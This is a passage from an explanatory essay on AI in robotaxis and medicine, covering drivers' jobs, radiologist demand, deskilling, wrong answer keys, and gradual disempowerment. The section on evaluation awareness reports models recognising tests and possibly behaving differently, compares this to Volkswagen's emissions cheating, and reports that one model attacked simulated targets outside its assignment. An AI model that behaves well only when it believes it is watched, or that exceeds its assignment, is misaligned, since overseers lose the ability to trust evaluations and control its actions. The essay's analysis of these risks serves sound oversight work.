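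This could partly explain a disagreement in Atlanta reported in Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026). A drivers' union says its members report lower pay and longer waits since Waymo arrived in June 2025. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, says drivers there are "making more money" but that Uber is recruiting fewer of them. The union has no combined data on incomes and accepts that higher gas and insurance costs could also contribute. Uber's claim is also inconclusive because it leaves out people who stopped driving or never got the chance to start.

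### The new jobs

Robotaxi companies still need people to clean, charge and repair the cars and to assist them remotely. Remote assistance creates few jobs compared with driving. When Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide, staffing those positions around the clock would have taken about 300 full-time workers. About half of the agents were in the Philippines, so an American driver who lost work couldn't easily move into one of those jobs.

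Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote help 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hubbard. The rate stayed at 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles as the cars drove more, so a bigger fleet will need more remote agents unless the software improves.

Robotaxis have to be cleaned and serviced locally, and some former Lyft drivers now do this work on Waymos, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords*. These jobs may suit people who want regular shifts, but they don't let workers choose their hours. Companies also have a strong reason to employ few workers per car, since a robotaxi that needed its own full-time attendant would save little on labor.

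### What drivers want and what cities have done

The Atlanta union wants a fee of 50 cents to $1 on each robotaxi ride to pay for retraining and grants. At Waymo's September ridership in California, a $1 fee would raise about $19 million a year. That is roughly $4,100 for each of the 4,500 full-time jobs those rides might represent, enough for a short course but far less than a year's pay. The union also wants to keep robotaxis from picking up passengers at the airport. Waymo has offered to create a $20 million fund for displaced drivers and argues that its technology will create new jobs.

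Drivers have had more success opposing robotaxis in places where the cars haven't started carrying passengers. The Massachusetts governor dropped a plan to legalize driverless ride-hailing after objections from labor groups, including a union representing 70,000 app drivers (Wilkins, 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*). Unions have also told a committee in Cambridge, Massachusetts, about the economic and safety risks (Petersen, 2026, *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo*). In New York City, opposition from the mayor, the taxi lobby and unions has kept Waymo out (Popa, 2026, *New York City has defeated Waymo*).

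The Minneapolis City Council voted to require a human safety monitor in every robotaxi, which supporters said would protect thousands of jobs. The mayor called the rules a back-door ban and vetoed them. Seven members voted to override the veto, two short of the number needed, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). Requiring monitors would have preserved some jobs, but it would have been a poor safety measure because people who watch a reliable machine tend to stop paying attention.

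A bill in Washington, D.C., takes a more gradual approach. The version released in November would let ride-hail drivers bargain collectively and would limit each company to 200 robotaxis, according to *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026). For the first three years, a quarter of the fee revenue left after costs would go toward retraining displaced drivers for jobs in the industry. The cap would probably protect more jobs than the retraining, but it would also delay any reduction in crashes.

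Uber has sided with a union to slow driverless cars. Sellers (2026), in *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union*, attributes this to Uber's rivalry with Waymo. Uber can sincerely support its drivers and still benefit from delaying a competitor.

### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten, and both periods have now passed.

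This was badly wrong as a forecast about jobs. The Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016, according to The New York Times. Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress magazine that American radiology programs offered a record 1,208 training positions in 2025. Average pay had reached $520,000, 48% more than in 2015 and about 9% more after inflation.

Workloads have grown too. The Royal College of Radiologists reported that the number of radiologists in the UK grew 4.7% in 2024, while demand for CT and MRI scans grew about 8%.

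Following Hinton's advice would have made the shortage worse. Radiology training takes about five years after medical school in the United States. If programs had stopped taking trainees in 2017, the country would have had roughly 5,500 fewer radiologists by 2026, about 15% of its current radiology workforce.

Hinton's forecast of what AI could do was more accurate. Software can match radiologists at some narrow tasks, and European rules now let it clear some normal images alone. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

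### Why demand for radiologists grew

Reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. A 2013 study of Canadian hospital radiologists found that image reading took up about 36% of their time. They also supervised scans, performed procedures, taught trainees and advised other doctors.

If AI halved the time a radiologist spends reading scans, it would save only 18% of their working hours. A 22% increase in the number of scans would use up that saving, assuming the other work grew in proportion. Faster reading can lead to more scans, because doctors order them more readily when results come back quickly. Mousa notes that the switch from film to digital images made radiologists much faster, but the use of scans also grew.

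The growth shows that automating part of a job doesn't necessarily reduce the number of people doing it. But aging populations would have raised demand even without AI, so AI may not have created the extra work for radiologists.

Drivers can't expect the same protection. Even if robotaxis make rides cheaper and people take twice as many, the extra robotaxi rides won't need drivers. The same will apply to radiologists whenever software reports an image without them. If AI clears 30% of a hospital's X-rays, the total number of X-rays would have to rise by 43% for radiologists to have as many to read as before.

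Doctors' organizations have mostly argued for using AI to assist doctors. The American Medical Association calls it "augmented intelligence" to emphasize this. In 2020 the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America told the FDA that autonomous imaging AI needed much more testing and monitoring before it was used. Their members have a financial interest in this position, but the call for more testing was sound. Microsoft also says its diagnostic AI will complement doctors, because their work is broader than diagnosis. It too has a financial interest in saying so, since it hopes to sell the system to hospitals.

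### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Deskilling* happens when people lose a skill because they rely on a machine to do the task. The best-known evidence in medicine is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can analyze the live video and mark suspicious spots.

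The researchers studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced this kind of AI in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the AI arrived, they used it for some patients but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

| | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
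|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. It was still lower after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex. An American study published in 2014 found that each extra percentage point in the detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of later colorectal cancer. If that relationship is causal and applies here, a 6-point fall would raise the risk by about 20%.

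But the study doesn't prove that using AI caused the fall. The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else could have changed at the same time. The centers performed 74% more colonoscopies in the second period, for example, and the doctors may have been more tired or rushed.

The last row of the table is another reason for doubt, because doctors using AI found adenomas less often than they had before it arrived. If the AI helped and only unaided skill had declined, the rate with AI should have been at least as high as before. The difference could be due to chance, but the later patients may also have had fewer adenomas, or the heavier workload may have affected everyone.

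Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over 2,000 procedures, so a change in habits seems more likely. An earlier eye-tracking experiment found that doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when the AI was on. A doctor who got used to waiting for a marker to appear might search less carefully without one. If so, the problem might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

A better study would randomly assign some doctors to work with AI for a year and others to work without it, then test both groups unaided.

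### Trainees who never learn the task alone

The Polish doctors had learned to find adenomas before they used AI. Doctors who train with AI from the start may never learn to find them without it, a problem that Raja-Elie Abdulnour and colleagues called "never-skilling" in The New England Journal of Medicine in 2025.

The clearest experiments come from outside medicine. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students math practice with or without AI. Compared with students who practiced without AI, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

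In a 2026 experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin at Anthropic, 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar set of coding tools. Those who had AI help scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who didn't. Both experiments tested learning over a short time, whereas doctors train for years with supervisors who can notice gaps. Even so, the experiments show that doing a task well with AI is weak evidence of having learned it.

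AI can also change which cases trainees see. If software cleared as many normal chest X-rays as the more optimistic studies suggest, the share of normal X-rays among those left for people to read could fall from about 45% to 21%. Trainees would see fewer healthy lungs and might start to expect disease too often. Hospitals could have trainees read some of the cleared X-rays, but this would use up some of the time the software saved.

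### When the system stops

Lost skill is a safety problem because people must take over when automation fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation takes away workers' routine practice but leaves them the hardest situations. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France plane over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots mishandled the plane, and it stalled and crashed, killing all 228 people on board.

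Some skills may fade faster than others. In a 2014 simulator study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, airline pilots had mostly kept their hand-flying skills, but many had trouble tracking the plane's position and recognizing instrument failures without automation. This suggests that doctors need to practice deciding what to look for and what to do next, as well as physical technique.

A reserve also needs enough people. AI cut radiologists' readings by 44% in Sweden's mammography trial. If a screening program reduced its staff to match, the remaining radiologists would have to do 79% more readings on a day when the software failed. Routine mammograms could wait a few days, but scans for suspected strokes have to be read right away.

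Cities could face the same problem with transport. If robotaxis provide 15% of rides and all of them stop, human drivers need to provide 18% more rides to replace the lost ones. If robotaxis provide 80%, human drivers need to provide five times as many rides as before. Such a shutdown is plausible, since Waymo suspended its San Francisco service during the 2025 power cut. A city that expects robotaxis to dominate may need to pay some drivers to stay available.

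Clinics can protect doctors' unaided skills by turning the AI off for some sessions, such as one in ten. This would give doctors practice and let the clinic track how well they do alone, though patients in those sessions would lose any benefit from the AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in Poland, a clinic would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies before the decline and another 820 after it. At one session in ten, that means more than 8,000 colonoscopies in each period, so detecting a decline would take time and small clinics would have to pool their results.

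## What changes if the AI is better than anyone who could check it?

The doctors who review Utah's AI prescriptions can stop a bad prescription only if they recognize that it's bad. If an AI became better than any doctor at prescribing, many of the prescriptions that looked like mistakes to doctors would be correct, and experts could no longer tell which ones were real mistakes.

No AI system is better at the whole of driving or medicine than anyone who could check it. But on some written tests, AI already makes fewer mistakes than the people who wrote the answers.

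### When the answer key is wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished physics calculations, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The best agent, which used OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right. The researchers at first thought it had failed several more, but when they went back to the experts behind those problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. Each corrected answer matched the AI's. With only 50 problems, each uncorrected error would have lowered the AI's score by two percentage points.

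Older physics tests have the same fault. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine questions from three tests that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. In 148 of 152 cases, the question, the answer key or the marking was wrong. Some of the errors were trivial. One marking program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key listed √6P/18, which is the same amount.

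This audit could raise the model's score but not lower it, because the physicists didn't recheck answers that had originally been marked correct. If the model's answer had matched an error in the key, nobody would have noticed.

In medicine, AIs are often graded against doctors' opinions. Suppose doctors label 1,000 scans as normal or abnormal and get 950 right. An AI that imitates them perfectly repeats their 50 mistakes and scores 100%. Another AI gets 990 right, and its mistakes are unrelated to the doctors'. It agrees with only about 941 of their labels, so it scores 94%. A regulator relying on these scores would prefer the first AI, even though it makes five times as many mistakes.

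The physicists could settle their disagreements with the AI because anyone with the right training can redo a calculation, and checking a solution is usually easier than finding one. Some diagnoses can also be checked. If an AI suspects a rare disease that no doctor had considered, a biopsy may show whether it is right. Other diagnoses depend on judgment. In the Boston study of Google's AMIE, about half of the final diagnoses had not been confirmed by any test. If AMIE had been right about one of these and the doctors wrong, the study would probably have counted AMIE's answer as an error.

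### Waiting for the outcome

Another way to check an AI is to see what happens to the people affected by its decisions. This works well for driving because a crash is obvious right away, even to someone who drives worse than the software. Waymo's injury rate would still be meaningful if its cars became far better than any human driver, although serious crashes would be so rare that measuring further improvement would take longer.

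A missed tumor may take years to cause symptoms, and doctors may never discover that a diagnosis was needless. If an AI finds a tiny cancer that would never have grown and surgeons remove it, the patient stays well, just as they would if the surgery had cured them.

National figures on thyroid cancer screening in South Korea showed that many operations were unnecessary, but doctors could not tell from a patient's record whether that patient had needed surgery. Ahn, Kim and Welch reported in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in 2014 that doctors there diagnosed thyroid cancer 15 times as often in 2011 as in 1993, while the death rate stayed about the same. Nearly all of the patients diagnosed had surgery.

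A more sensitive AI could cause the same problem for many diseases at once. Pathologists would agree that the growths it found were cancers, so a test of accuracy would miss the harm. A long randomized trial could reveal it, but the company would probably have replaced the software before the trial ended.

### Who decides what the AI should aim for?

An AI that reads every scan correctly can still do harm if it has the wrong goal. A diagnostic system, for example, may have to weigh accuracy against the cost of tests. Microsoft's MAI-DxO diagnosed 79.9% of its cases correctly at about $2,400 each when it had a budget, and 81.9% at $4,735 each when it didn't. The two-point gap could be due to chance, but at these rates, removing the budget would add $233,500 in spending per 100 patients and produce two more correct diagnoses, at about $117,000 each.

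A developer could write the system's goal as:

*score = V × chance of a correct diagnosis − cost of tests*

*V* is the dollar value of a correct diagnosis. If *V* is $50,000, two more percentage points of accuracy are worth $1,000 per patient, so the system should skip the extra $2,335 of tests. If *V* is $200,000, the same gain is worth $4,000, so the system should order the tests.

Whoever sets *V* decides how thoroughly doctors investigate. An insurer might want a low value, and a hospital that earns money from tests might want a high one. Patients would reasonably want it higher for a treatable cancer than for a cold. Greater medical skill can't settle the right value, because choosing it means deciding how much to spend and on whom. Hospitals should at least publish the value they use, so that patients and regulators can object.

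The formula also leaves things out, such as the risk of the test itself. Suppose a $300 biopsy kills one patient in 2,000, and a $1,500 scan gives the same information safely. A system that counts only dollars and correct diagnoses will choose the biopsy.

A poor measure can become more dangerous when a stronger system optimizes for it. While a weak system considers a few familiar tests, most of which are good for patients, a stronger one searches through many more plans and is more likely to find one that scores well but harms the patient. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once it becomes a target.

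In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* on a program American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. It used predicted cost as a measure of health. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so its predictions made Black patients look healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Predicting costs more accurately would not have solved the problem, because the costs themselves understated how sick Black patients were.

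Tests of medical chatbots have a milder version of this problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that longer answers can score higher on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because they have more chances to include something that earns points. On the version for clinicians, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowers Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7. OpenAI could correct for length because people had noticed its effect, but they might never notice if a system raised its score in a way that experts mistook for good medicine.

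### Models that know they are being tested

From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the US with software that detected emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but a general-purpose AI model may learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it to, since test scenarios often look artificial.

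Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At Astra's highest reasoning setting, the figure was 50.6%. Astra seldom misbehaved in these tests, but OpenAI reports that Apollo did not consider this substantial evidence about how well its behavior matches what its developers want, because Astra so often recognized that it was being evaluated and Apollo had only three days to test it.

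Anthropic has had similar results. *Evaluation Awareness* (hugobowne) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview commented on being tested about 30% more than an earlier model did, though Anthropic attributed the rise mainly to more refusals and different wording. In 2025, the company withheld the full results of one set of tests because Claude Haiku 4.5 had often shown that it recognized them. Anthropic also said it expected the model to recognize tests without mentioning it (quoted in Willison, 2025), and counting a model's comments can't show how often that happens.

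Suppose a medical model cuts corners in 1% of cases, but never in cases it identifies as tests. If it identifies half of the test cases, testers will measure a rate of 0.5%. If it identifies 98% of them, they will measure 0.02%, one-fiftieth of the true rate. More test cases of the same kind won't help, because the rule of three works only if the model behaves the same way in test cases as in real ones.

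A model that recognizes a test may not behave differently. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its staff's past coding tasks using Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misconduct than Sol.

A model might also behave worse in a test if it thinks the situation isn't real. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Astra sometimes attacked simulated targets outside its assignment. The institute couldn't tell how much Astra's suspicion that the targets were simulated had influenced the attacks.

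These were tests for misconduct, not medical exams. There is also no reason to think that narrow software for reading retinal photographs can recognize a test. For general-purpose models, though, approval should depend partly on how they handle real cases. If a clinic randomly picks 5% of an AI's completed decisions for review, the model can't identify them in advance. The clinic would still need a reviewer or an outcome that could expose a mistake.

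### Should medical and driving AI stay narrow?

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, argued in the 2025 essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* for limits on AI's scope and independence. Suleyman favors superhuman systems for particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, partly because it's unclear how anyone could contain a general system designed to keep getting smarter. A superhuman diagnostician that can only suggest diagnoses has fewer ways to cause harm than one that also controls a hospital's budget.

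In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that AI could surpass people at every task without any single system doing them all. Companies would build separate services, each with a limited job. In a hospital, one service might read a scan, another might propose a treatment and a third might check the proposal for errors. None of them would need long-term goals, and the hospital could replace one without replacing the others.

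The main objection to insisting on narrow AI is that general-purpose models now often perform best. An ordinary commercial agent with no special preparation for physics won the physics test by Chandra and colleagues. A general-purpose model provides most of MAI-DxO's accuracy, and another outscored NVIDIA's largest driving model on unfamiliar road scenes. Broader systems can also protect patients. IDx-DR looks for a single eye disease, so it can clear someone who has early glaucoma, which a broader system might notice. Requiring narrow AI could therefore mean worse care.

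Separate services also provide less protection if they all rely on the same model. One of MAI-DxO's five roles is to challenge the leading diagnosis, but a single model plays all five, so a flaw that leads it to a wrong diagnosis may also keep it from noticing the error.

A better compromise is to give a general-purpose model a narrow job. In Utah, Doctronic's AI may only renew prescriptions for drugs on a list, however much information it has about other treatments. Waymo uses large models to train smaller ones that run in its cars. According to Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation*, the company is developing an advanced model specifically for healthcare with the Mayo Clinic. The clinic will own the model and use it first in its own hospitals.

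These limits restrict what the AI can do directly, but they protect less well against bad advice, because doctors who can't tell that the advice is wrong may follow it.

### Losing control one sensible decision at a time

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could permanently lose control of society without any AI seizing power. Companies currently need workers, and governments need taxpayers, so both have reasons to care what people want. If AI did nearly all the work, those reasons would weaken. The conference version, *Position*, gives the example of a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, which therefore has little incentive to represent its citizens.

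Each step toward this could be sensible, since a company that refused to use a cheaper and better AI would lose business to competitors. But as people's work became less valuable, they would also have less power to stop the next step. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent this, and that making each AI do what its designers intend wouldn't be enough. The blogger Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees and knows of no good solution.

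*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that relying on AI isn't in itself disempowerment. People often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the goals and rules. Disempowerment by robotaxis and hospital AI depends on whether people could still change those rules or take the work back.

### Could a city take control back from robotaxis?

So far, cities and states have been able to resist robotaxis. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and New York City has kept the company out altogether. This supports a criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that worsens the problem but leave out the public resistance that could slow or reverse it.

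*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people might keep control over the things they care about without directly controlling AI. A city that can see a company's crash record and withdraw its permit has much of the control it needs without controlling every turn a car makes.

But that control partly depends on having an alternative. Drivers' unions helped keep driverless ride-hailing out of Massachusetts. If robotaxis provided nearly all rides, those unions would have few members, and banning the cars would leave many people stranded. The drivers would lose political influence along with their work, which is a small example of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Passengers and pedestrians would still have votes, though, so the drivers' loss wouldn't leave everyone powerless.

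### Could a hospital take control back?

A hospital might first let AI sort its X-rays and then let it clear the normal ones. If an audit found that radiologists were wrong four times out of five when they overruled the AI, the hospital might stop letting them do so and then hire fewer radiologists. Every decision would be reasonable, and patients might be better off for years.

If a later version of the software started to recommend needless operations, few people at the hospital could notice, and training new radiologists would take years. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar chain, in which delegation weakens human skills until people can no longer challenge the AI's decisions. For now this is only a possibility. The number of radiologists is still growing, and the evidence that AI makes doctors lose their skills is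 inconclusive.

A hospital might still have a doctor sign every report, but signing doesn't give the doctor control over the decision. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns against using people merely to absorb liability, a role that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". After Uber's self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, prosecutors charged the operator but not the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

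*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that the most convincing versions of their story either require AI with the wrong goals or end with a few people holding power rather than everyone losing it. It also argues that people without wages could still own companies and tax whatever AI earned, that handing decisions to AI with the right goals could be very good, and that society could deal with problems as they appeared.

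If an AI reads scans better than radiologists do, letting them overrule it would hurt patients, which is a persuasive reason to hand over the decision. But doing so could also leave power with a few people, which is less reassuring. If one company's software read every scan in a country, its managers could set the trade-off between accuracy and cost for everyone.

Dealing with problems as they appear is more realistic for robotaxis than for hospitals, where needless operations could go unnoticed for a decade. To find them sooner, hospitals could randomly assign a small share of patients to have their scans read by radiologists instead of the AI, then compare deaths and operations over the following years. This would also keep some radiologists in practice. If the AI were better, those patients would get somewhat worse readings, so they would have to agree to take part. The program would also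 look like a waste of money in any year when the software seemed to work well, so a regulator should probably require it instead of letting each hospital decide whether to fund it.
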